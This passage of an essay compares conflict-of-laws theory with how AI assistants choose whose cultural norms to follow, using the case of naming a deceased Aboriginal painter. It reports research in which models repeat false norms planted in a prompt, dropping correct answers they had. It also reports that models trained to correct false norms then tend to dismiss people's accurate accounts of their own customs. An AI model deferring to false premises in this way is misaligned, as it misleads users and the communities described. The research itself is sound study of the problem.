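Naming the country helped, especially for countries outside the English-speaking world, but stating the norm helped more. For 3,495 scenarios, the researchers could also state a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others. The value alone produced matching advice in 61% to 75% of cases, no better overall than the country alone. The country and value together produced it in 76% to 89%. A value identifies what matters in a situation, but often doesn't specify what someone there would do.

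These results also suggest that multiple-choice tests overstate models' abilities. Given the country and two options, the models picked the documented behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases, well above their scores when they wrote their own advice.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. When the prompt falsely stated that Indonesians open presents immediately, for example, the models usually repeated this as the local custom. Mostly, the models had the right answer available but did not use it to check the prompt. In a sample of cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country, they kept to the correct answer only 25.5% and 17.6% of the time after reading a false norm. When the researchers blocked the models' internal access to the false statement, these figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%.

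The models' resistance to a false norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the models resisted it in 5% to 7.5% of cases. When the prompt also added that the user doubted the norm, resistance rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. A court also gives weight to an expert's credentials, but the other side can question the expert. If the curator's assistant found a web page titled "Guide to Aboriginal customs" that described a practice the painter's family had abandoned, the assistant would probably follow the page.

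Arif and colleagues reduced this problem by training the models on examples in which the answer corrects a false norm. The models then gave the documented answer in 85% to 93% of cases despite the false norm. But they followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before. The researchers warn that such a model might dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. If the painter's niece said that her family does not observe the mourning custom, the assistant could tell her she was mistaken.

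The study tested small and medium-sized models, and larger ones may resist false norms better. It also treats each country's entry in the Atlas as correct, although an entry cannot describe every community in a country.

*NORMCRAFT* separates establishing a norm from writing the response, much as a court separates proving foreign law from applying it. One model states the relevant norms, and a second uses them to answer. On 483 questions with a cultural element, using a separate model to state the norms raised the share of answers that included at least one of the expected norms from 52.4% to 76.8%. With Claude Opus 5.5 stating the norms, the share was 84.3%. Even then, on average only about half of an answer's claims about norms matched the reference, although some of the others may have been true. The main advantage for the catalogue is that someone could read and correct the stated norm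 before the assistant used it.

### PACT and the treatment of outsiders

The studies by Eriksson and by Arif cover what is appropriate in a society, but not whether that depends on who is acting. The curator is an outsider to the painter's community, and communities may expect less of outsiders, or something different.

Borah and colleagues built this distinction into PACT, the test in which models choose between a local norm and a personal preference. Each case has an *actor*, who has to decide what to do, and a *receiver*, whose country supplies the norm. The actor comes from that country, a nearby one or a distant one. In one case, a young man or woman from Niger has eaten at a restaurant in the United States and can either leave the customary tip of 15% to 20% or round up the bill. The researchers also varied both people's ages and genders, which produced 318,720 cases.

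On average, the models let the actor depart from the norm in 12.2% of cases when both people came from the same country, and in up to 16.7% when the actor came from elsewhere. This slightly greater freedom for outsiders could reflect a sensible assumption that visitors know less about local norms and are less obliged to follow them. But the effect was small compared with the difference between models, whose rates ranged from 0.8% to 34.2%.

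The receiver's country also had a larger effect than the actor's origin. Llama most readily set aside norms from Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least readily those from Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Borah and colleagues warn that such patterns may come from stereotypes in the training data. In the catalogue case, an assistant told only that the painter was Australian might treat the mourning custom as casually as Sydney dinner-party etiquette.

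PACT also shows how models respond to consent. On average, the larger models allowed a departure from the norm in 1.9% of cases when only the actor wanted it, and in 26.2% when the receiver wanted it too. They still chose the norm in about three-quarters of the cases where nobody present wanted it. An assistant that behaved this way might leave the painter's name out of the note even after the family had asked to include it. This would break the custom the assistant meant to follow, which leaves the decision to the family.

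PACT measures how much freedom models give outsiders, but not how much the host communities would give them. A community might forgive a tourist who says a dead person's name aloud and still expect a publisher to ask first, because a publisher has time to ask and reaches more people. The curator should therefore ask what the family expects of a catalogue written by an outsider, rather than how relatives speak among themselves.

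### When a community has no single answer

Borah and colleagues presented 63 situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

The country where a situation took place was the best predictor of whether people chose to follow the norm. Removing it from the analysis worsened the fit by 67 points for people's own choices and 53 for their judgments of what was appropriate. Removing the participant's country worsened the fit by 18 and 23 points, and age and gender made no significant difference. The situation's country may have mattered partly because of which situations the researchers chose for each country.

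The researchers measured agreement by the share of people who chose the more popular option, so an even split counts as 50% agreement. Agreement was lowest when people judged situations in their own country.

| Where the situation took place | Would follow the norm | Judged following it appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
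| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

One explanation is that people know the exceptions to their own customs but have only a simple picture of other people's. The instructions may have added to this effect by explaining that one option followed the local expectation and the other the actor's preference. Someone in Leeds who is told that Afghans expect guests to remove their shoes has little reason to doubt it, whereas an Afghan might know homes where nobody minds. Outsiders may therefore agree because they defer to what they are told, so their agreement is weak evidence that they know the custom.

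The exact figures deserve some caution. The researchers calculated agreement within subgroups, and reported shares such as 66.7% and 83.3% suggest that some subgroups had only a handful of people, which tends to inflate the measured agreement. The participants also came from only five countries and judged everyday manners, so people might disagree more or less about mourning.

Still, the result weakens an assumption behind every choice rule, that the selected community has a clear norm. In one situation, 80% of Brazilian participants said it was appropriate to accept a host's coffee, but only 20% would have accepted it themselves late in the day. The norm here is fairly clear, though people often ignore it, and an assistant could report it as a norm with many exceptions. In another situation, participants divided evenly over whether a dinner guest in the United States should help clear the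 table, both in what they would do and in what they thought appropriate. An assistant would mislead the user if it reported either side as the American custom.

Borah and colleagues tested whether a model's answers varied more on questions that divided people, and found at best a weak correlation of 0.24. A model may therefore sound as certain about a norm that divides a community as about one that nearly everyone accepts.

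### Who may speak for the community

When members disagree, an outsider has to decide whose account to believe. Asking the leaders is simplest, but they may describe the norms that suit them. The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder has proposed that courts treat elites and dissenters equally when hearing evidence about a community's norms. Knop and colleagues point out that the procedure for proving foreign law already allows this, since each party can present its own account.

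In the share dispute, for instance, Yoshiko could offer evidence that name-only ownership is tied to a custom by which the eldest son succeeds his father. Toru could answer that women often hold considerable power behind the scenes in family companies, or that globalisation has eroded the custom. The judge has to decide which account best describes Japanese law as it is, and she cannot choose Toru's merely because it is more egalitarian. Knop and colleagues caution against assuming that women will describe their culture in more egalitarian terms than men do. Young people may not favour looser norms either, since a painter's granddaughter may want stricter observance than her grandfather did.

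People whose accounts of a custom deserve equal weight may not have equal authority to decide how it applies. If the painter's niece says that most people her age no longer avoid the names of the dead, she is a good source on what her generation does, and her account may be more current than an old book. But if the custom leaves the decision to the painter's children, she can't give permission on their behalf. An officer at a land council may likewise describe the custom accurately without having any right to waive it. A relative's authority over the name also doesn't include a veto over what critics write about the paintings.

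An assistant can't work out from general knowledge which relatives have this authority, because the community's rules determine it. The curator should first find out who decides through one of the contacts SBS recommends, then ask that person for permission to publish a note with the subject's name and a portrait online, readable anywhere and with no closing date. The request needs this detail because a relative who agrees to a vague question about a tribute may be picturing a printed leaflet.

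The family may give the curator an answer that differs from every published description of the custom. She should follow it, because the published descriptions themselves defer to the family. Similarly, the UK Supreme Court allows general inferences about foreign law only when there is no better evidence. A model's information about Aboriginal mourning customs is useful for alerting the curator that she needs to ask, and for deciding what to do in the meantime, but the family's answer is better evidence than anything the model can infer.

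If the painter's son and daughter share the authority to decide and disagree, the curator knows whose norm applies but not whether to print the name. The assistant can tell her that the family is divided, and it should not treat the more convenient answer as the family's view.

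## Whether choice rules can settle the matter

A choice rule can direct the curator to the painter's family and still leave her without an answer, because the son and daughter may disagree. Whether that is a failure depends on what the rule is supposed to achieve. A *determinate* rule yields one answer, but people use the word for at least three different properties:

- The rule is *definite* if it has exactly one output for any given set of facts.
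- It is *reproducible* if different deciders who apply it to the same case reach the same output.
- Its output is *uniquely justified* if the reasons favour that output over every other.

Any two careful people would apply the rule "follow the community whose name comes first in the alphabet" in the same way, but neither the curator nor the family has any reason to accept the result. The rule "follow the norm with the strongest claim" may identify a uniquely justified answer, if there is one, but careful people will often disagree about what that answer is.

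A decider can also be consistent without agreeing with anyone else. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. The systems gave advice 158,388 times. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Both models date from 2025, and they were giving advice rather than applying a choice rule, but the result shows how much two assistants can differ when each relies on its own judgment.

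### The argument in four premises

The argument that choice rules make the answer determinate has four premises:

1. Each issue has one connecting factor.
2. The assistant can observe the fact that the connecting factor refers to.
3. The chosen community has one norm on the issue.
4. The communities involved accept the choice rule.
5. Therefore, the choice rule determines the response.

A choice rule is definite, and should be largely reproducible, if each issue has one connecting factor, the assistant can observe that factor, and the community it points to has one norm. If the communities have also accepted the rule, its results are easier to justify, because people who have agreed to a rule have less reason to complain when it goes against them. But even if all four premises were true, the result might not be the only justified one, because the communities might have accepted a different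 rule just as willingly, and that rule might have given the opposite answer.

Joseph Beale's territorial theory would make the first premise true automatically, because "one and only one law" would govern each event, as *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* explains. Legislators achieve the same result by choosing a factor. A developer could too, for instance by writing that the norms of a dead person's community determine whether to print the name, and the premise would then be true for that developer's assistant. Another developer could choose the place of publication instead, and both would still have to decide whether naming the painter is an issue of mourning or of artistic credit.

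Whether the second premise holds depends on the factor. The company knows where it offers the assistant, but models often get a user's country wrong, and nobody can observe the catalogue's future readers. The easiest factors to observe also tend to be the least relevant, since the place of deployment has little to do with anyone's grief. The painter's community is partly observable. The request names the painter, and the curator can ask the family, although the assistant can't check what she reports.

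The third premise is often false, since people disagree about their own communities' customs. A norm that leaves the decision to the family reduces this problem, because the curator has to find out what a few people want instead of what a whole community thinks. If the family members disagree, the assistant needs a further rule, such as waiting until they agree. That rule would settle how the assistant responds, but it wouldn't resolve the family's disagreement.

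### Acceptance of the choice rule

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because communities can disagree about choice rules as much as they disagree about naming the dead, and each may hold a rule that favours its own norm. The curator's colleagues may think a writer should follow the conventions of her profession, while the painter's relatives may think the dead person's community decides, wherever the text appears.

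Lawyers have standard ways to resolve a clash between two rules of the same legal system. Markovich (2019), in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, lists three that go back to Roman law: a higher rule prevails over a lower one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. None of them works between countries, because states recognise each other's legal systems as equals. Each legislature instead ranks the facts of a case, for example by putting a dead person's citizenship above the location of the property in an inheritance. But another country's legislature may rank the same facts differently, and nobody has the authority to correct either.

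Banu quotes the legal scholar Arthur von Mehren, who wrote that when a rule affects people from communities that don't share values, the social and political basis for accepting it is "significantly diminished". A person who loses a purely domestic case at least lives under the legislature that made the rule, while the painter's family has no such connection to a US company's policy team.

A choice rule might earn acceptance by considering what each community cares about, as interest analysis tries to do. Brilmayer and Seidell raise a difficulty in *Jurisdictional Realism*. A state's "interests" may be the ones the state thinks it has, or constructs that others devise and impose on it paternalistically. A community whose own account is decisive can claim an interest in everything written about it, but if an outsider decides, the community may not recognise the interest as its own. For example,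 a developer that misjudged the purpose of the mourning custom would have considered the community's "interests" and still applied a rule the community had not accepted.

A defender could weaken the premise and require only that the communities *could reasonably* accept the rule. This is more plausible, since no developer can ask everyone. But the curator could reasonably accept a rule that favours writers, and the family could reasonably accept one that favours the subject. If more than one rule passes the test, someone still has to choose between them.

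### When each community defers to the other

Disagreement about choice rules can produce a circle. Lawyers call this problem *renvoi*, French for "sending back".

Markovich describes a real case. Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian, moved to France, lived there for decades with a French partner and became a French citizen. When he died, his siblings asked a Hungarian notary to settle the inheritance of his house in Hungary. Under Hungary's choice rule, the law of his country of citizenship governed the inheritance, so the notary had to look to French law. But French law includes its own choice rule, under which the law of the place where a house stands governs its inheritance. The house stood in Hungary, so the French rule pointed back to Hungarian law, which includes the rule pointing to France.

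The same thing can happen with informal norms. Suppose the curator's community holds that writers should follow the customs of the people they write about, while the painter's community holds that outsiders who write for outsiders should follow their own customs. Each community defers to the other, so an assistant that follows both choice rules will never reach a norm about the name.

Courts have several ways to stop two countries' choice rules from referring a case back and forth. A court can ignore the other country's choice rules and apply only that country's rules that directly settle the dispute. It can also follow the other country's choice rules and, if they refer the case back, apply its own law. In inheritance cases, English courts have sometimes used a third method, deciding as the foreign court would. This fails if the foreign court also tries to decide as the English court would.

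The table shows what these methods would mean for the note. The curator's norm is to print the name, and the family's is to omit it.

| Way of stopping | Starting from the curator's choice rule | Starting from the family's choice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the other community's choice rule | Omit the name | Print the name |
| Accept a reference back | Print the name | Omit the name |
| Decide as the other community would | Depends on the other community's method | Depends on the other community's method |

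A decider could also stop after a fixed number of references. When two communities refer the question to each other, an odd number leads to the other community's norm and an even number leads back to the starting community's. Whether the painter's name appeared would depend on whether someone had set the limit at three or four.

The facts of the case don't show which method is correct. The judge can find out where the house is and what each country's rules are, but not how many references to follow. Hungary's legislators decided that for their courts, telling them to ignore foreign choice rules except when a foreign law refers the case back to Hungary. The notary therefore used Hungarian inheritance law. Markovich suggests that the exception exists for the practical reason that any authority finds it easier to apply its own law. Other countries have decided differently, and Markovich asks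 what would have happened if Farkas's partner had started the proceedings in France.

### Whether a convention can end the regress

The circle is part of a more general regress. The curator and the family need a choice rule because their norms conflict. If their choice rules also conflict, they need another rule to choose between those, and they could disagree about that one as well.

Some regresses end harmlessly in a convention. A country can have everyone drive on the left even though nobody can prove that the left is the correct side. Drivers care a great deal about keeping to the same side as everyone else and hardly at all about which side it is, so any settled practice gives each of them a good reason to follow it.

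Choice rules for legal systems are partly like this. States that share Savigny's aim of uniform outcomes could reasonably prefer an imperfect shared rule to a collection of different ones. The parties to a case often care much more than the states do about which rule is chosen. In the Farkas case, a shared rule based on citizenship would have given the house to the heirs under French law, and one based on the house's location would have given it to the heirs under Hungarian law.

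The comparison with driving is weaker still for the catalogue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule of following the subject's norms is worth 3 to the painter's community and 1 to publishers, while a rule of following the writer's norms is worth 1 to the community and 3 to publishers. If having no shared rule is worth 0 to both, both sides prefer either rule to none, so a convention could form even though they disagree about which is best. But if some publishers ask families for permission anyway, having no shared rule might be worth 2 to the community. A convention of following the writer's norms would then leave the community worse off than with no rule, so it would have no reason to join.

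Communities might accept such a convention if they expected to benefit from it in other cases. People who write about others in one case will be the subject in another, so the gains and losses could even out. Joseph Story relied on a similar hope of reciprocity between states. A small community has less reason to accept the convention if outsiders write about it far more often than it writes about them.

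The regress therefore doesn't prevent a decision, because a court, a legislature or a developer can always stop it. It would be a problem only for someone who hoped to show, by adding further choice rules, that one stopping point is uniquely justified, because each added rule would need its own justification. An argument about fairness or harm might provide one, but the parties would then be arguing about the merits of the rules, which choice rules were supposed to let them avoid.

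### What logic can and cannot fix

Two formal models make this division between deciding and justifying more precise. Markovich represents an ordinary legal norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory in situation *a*. A choice rule is a pair (*A*, *N*), where *A* is a type of case, such as inheritance, and *N* is a whole legal system. The circle arises because *N* contains its own choice rules. If *N*<sub>CoL</sub> is the set of those rules, a court that ignores them applies *N* \ *N*<sub>CoL</sub>, everything in the foreign system except its choice rules.

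Van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues (2023), in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*, extended this work to chains of references. Their model uses four conditions:

- *Function*: each legal system has exactly one choice rule for each situation.
- *Loop*: the process stops when it reaches a system whose choice rules it has already considered.
- *Limit*: a system may set a maximum number of references.
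- *Renvoi*: a system may allow one reference beyond its limit if that reference leads back to the starting system.

Function and Loop apply to every system, and together they guarantee that the process ends. Each system refers the case to only one other, so a chain among *n* systems must revisit one of them within *n* references. Limit and Renvoi are optional, and no country adopts both.

One of their examples has three systems in a circle. System 1 refers the case to system 2, system 2 to system 3, and system 3 to system 1. Cases that start in system 1 or 3 stop after two references. A case that starts in system 2 can take a third, because the third leads back to system 2.

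| Where the case starts | Chain of references | Law applied |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 | System 3 |
| System 2 | 2 → 3 → 1 → 2 | System 2 |
| System 3 | 3 → 1 → 2 | System 2 |

System 2 requires an act called *s*, and system 1 prohibits it. Someone who wants *s* to be obligatory should start in system 2 or 3. System 1's prohibition never applies, even to a case that starts there. Such a case ends up under system 3, which requires both *q* and not-*q*, much as an assistant may select a community whose members are divided. Only *u* is obligatory wherever the case starts, because all three systems require it.

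A developer could use such a model to find a circle before any user encounters it, guarantee that the assistant reaches some community's norms, and identify the requirements that don't depend on where the analysis starts. For the catalogue, *u* might be giving the correct date of death. The assistant could apply such requirements without choosing between the communities.

The model cannot determine where the analysis should start or which limit a system should adopt, because both are inputs. It also assumes that each system has exactly one clear choice rule per situation. This is reasonable for a country with a statute, but an informal community may have several rival rules about outsiders, or none. Van Berkel and colleagues also postpone work on the public policy exception, which a developer would use to refuse a norm it found intolerable.

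Markovich nevertheless thinks that conflict of laws could offer insights for AI ethics, where people with different moral rules may have a stake in the same system's behaviour and no set of rules is accepted worldwide. The models support a modest version of this claim. Once people have agreed on the parts of a choice rule, they can use logic to make the rule definite, but logic gives them no reason to agree on those parts.

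### Evidence from courts

Whether choice rules are reproducible is partly an empirical question. Researchers have studied it in US courts, and most of the evidence comes from tort cases. Supporters of fixed rules, such as "apply the law of the place of the injury", expect them to be more predictable than flexible tests, such as "the most significant relationship".

In a 1992 study, the American law professor Patrick Borchers compared the results of tort decisions under different methods. According to *The Real Risk of Forum Shopping*, his statistics showed that courts using any of the modern methods were much more likely to apply their own state's law than courts using the older territorial rules. Their decisions can still be predictable. If every court always applied its own law, a claimant who knew which court would hear the case could predict the applicable law perfectly. But the method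 would not be reproducible across courts, because two courts would apply different laws to the same crash.

These figures also have limits as a measure of quality. Borchers (2000) cautioned that studies of this kind, including his own, count only yes-or-no outcomes. A count of how often courts applied their own law can't show whether they had good reasons for doing so. Claimants also choose where to sue, and may choose courts whose own law has a strong connection to the case.

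Whytock (2009), in *Myth of Mess?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about modern practice. He tested the common complaint that choice of law is a mess by examining US federal district court decisions in tort cases with international connections. He found that legal doctrine influenced the decisions, that they weren't biased towards domestic law, domestic parties or plaintiffs, and that they were "actually quite predictable". He thinks the findings plausibly extend to unpublished decisions and disputes between US states, but his evidence doesn't cover them directly. Decisions may also be predictable overall because most cases are easy, so his result doesn't show that two judges would agree on a hard one.

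An experiment can test this more directly by giving different judges the same case. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a realistic but fictitious case about a car accident. They varied three things at random:

- the court, in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the injury, or South Dakota, which uses the most significant relationship
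- which of two states, Kansas or Nebraska, was the place of the accident and which was the home of both parties
- whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party

If the judges had followed the law closely, changing the court or the place of the accident should have strongly affected their decisions. Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. In their summary for the blog Conflict of Laws, which Lutzi (2023) posted, they report that the fixed rule may have constrained judges more than the flexible test did. But the judges were less predictable than expected even when the rule seemed clear. Sympathy for one party made no detectable difference under either method, although judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both.

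The judges who were supposed to use the flexible test tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. A flexible test may therefore be more predictable in practice than its wording suggests, because judges fall back on a simple rule. This also makes the two methods harder to compare. The experiment was small, with an average of fewer than eight judges for each of its eight combinations of conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the methods.

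Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, combined experimental evidence with a comprehensive database of vehicle accident cases. He found some bias towards residents of the court's own state, but only in state courts, and some bias towards plaintiffs in both state and federal courts. He found no evidence that courts favoured their own law. This may be compatible with Borchers's result, although the two seem to conflict. A modern method can lead to the court's own law more often than a territorial rule does without any judge favouring that law, as it did in *Babcock*.

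The evidence gives some support to the claim that fixed rules are more predictable, but the advantage seems smaller than their supporters expected. Modern methods have also been less chaotic than their critics claimed. None of these studies shows that the predicted answer was right.

AI systems may be better than judges at applying a rule consistently. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner about experiments comparing the two. In a complex choice-of-law case, human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

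Together with the contract study, this suggests that a written rule can produce agreement that the models' own judgment doesn't. But a legal test case comes with its facts and law, whereas an assistant writing the catalogue note would have to work out what the painter's community expects before it could apply any rule. Posner also thinks the models' consistency may be a weakness, since law students apply rules in the same rigid way and few people would want students as judges. For close cases, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

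### What fixed rules cost in fairness

A fixed rule is predictable because whoever applies it makes no exceptions, but for the same reason it gives bad results in cases its drafters did not foresee. In *Babcock*, the old rule would have denied the passenger compensation, and in *Tolofson* Canada's Supreme Court accepted results of this kind. Banu notes that later Canadian decisions followed the law of the place of injury regardless of the result or the social and economic circumstances.

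People disagree about how serious this drawback is, partly because they disagree about what makes a choice of law just. Banu distinguishes two traditions. In *conflicts justice*, which is more common outside the United States, a choice is just if the law has the right connection to the people and events. In *material justice*, which has more support in the United States, a choice is just only if the result is fair. A supporter of conflicts justice could consider the Canadian result uniquely justified, while a supporter of material justice considers it a mistake. Cavers's objection to choosing a law without looking at its content belongs to the material justice tradition.

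A fixed rule for AI would have similar drawbacks. An assistant that always followed the subject's norms would leave the painter's name out of the letter to the estate's lawyer, and one that always followed the user's would include it in the relatives' memorial leaflet. The developer could add exceptions for such cases, but each one gives the assistant another category to apply, and with enough of them the fixed rule becomes a flexible test. The flexibility might be worth the loss of predictability where a mistake would cause serious distress, but not for choosing a spelling.

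### Is a published rule enough?

The best case for a published rule is that it lets people know what to expect, even if it isn't the only rule that could be justified. Courts decided thousands of cross-border disputes while scholars argued about the theory, and people could plan their affairs because they had some idea of what the courts would do. If a developer announced that its assistant withholds the names of the recently dead when their communities avoid using those names, unless the family agrees, the curator could contact the family early. Relatives could point to the rule if an assistant broke it, and outsiders could test whether the assistant follows it. People who dislike the rule could argue about one public sentence instead of trying to infer a policy from many private conversations. On this view, a rule is worth having even when people disagree about it, just as tax law is.

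The strongest reply is that a choice rule only moves the disagreement. The curator and the family disagree about whose norms should count, and a developer who chooses a rule favouring the subject or the writer is taking a side. The developer decides this once, in advance, and the family has even less influence over the developer than over the curator, who can at least telephone them and change her mind. A bad rule is also worse when it is applied consistently, because inconsistent writers would sometimes get it right. Publishing the rule lets the family see how the matter was decided against them, but they may still have no way to change it.

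The force of this reply depends on who writes the rule and who can revise it. If mourning communities helped draft the rule and could have it changed, the disagreement would shift to the rule itself, and they could argue their case before anyone printed a name. If the company wrote the rule alone, these communities would be objecting to a decision the company had already made for them.
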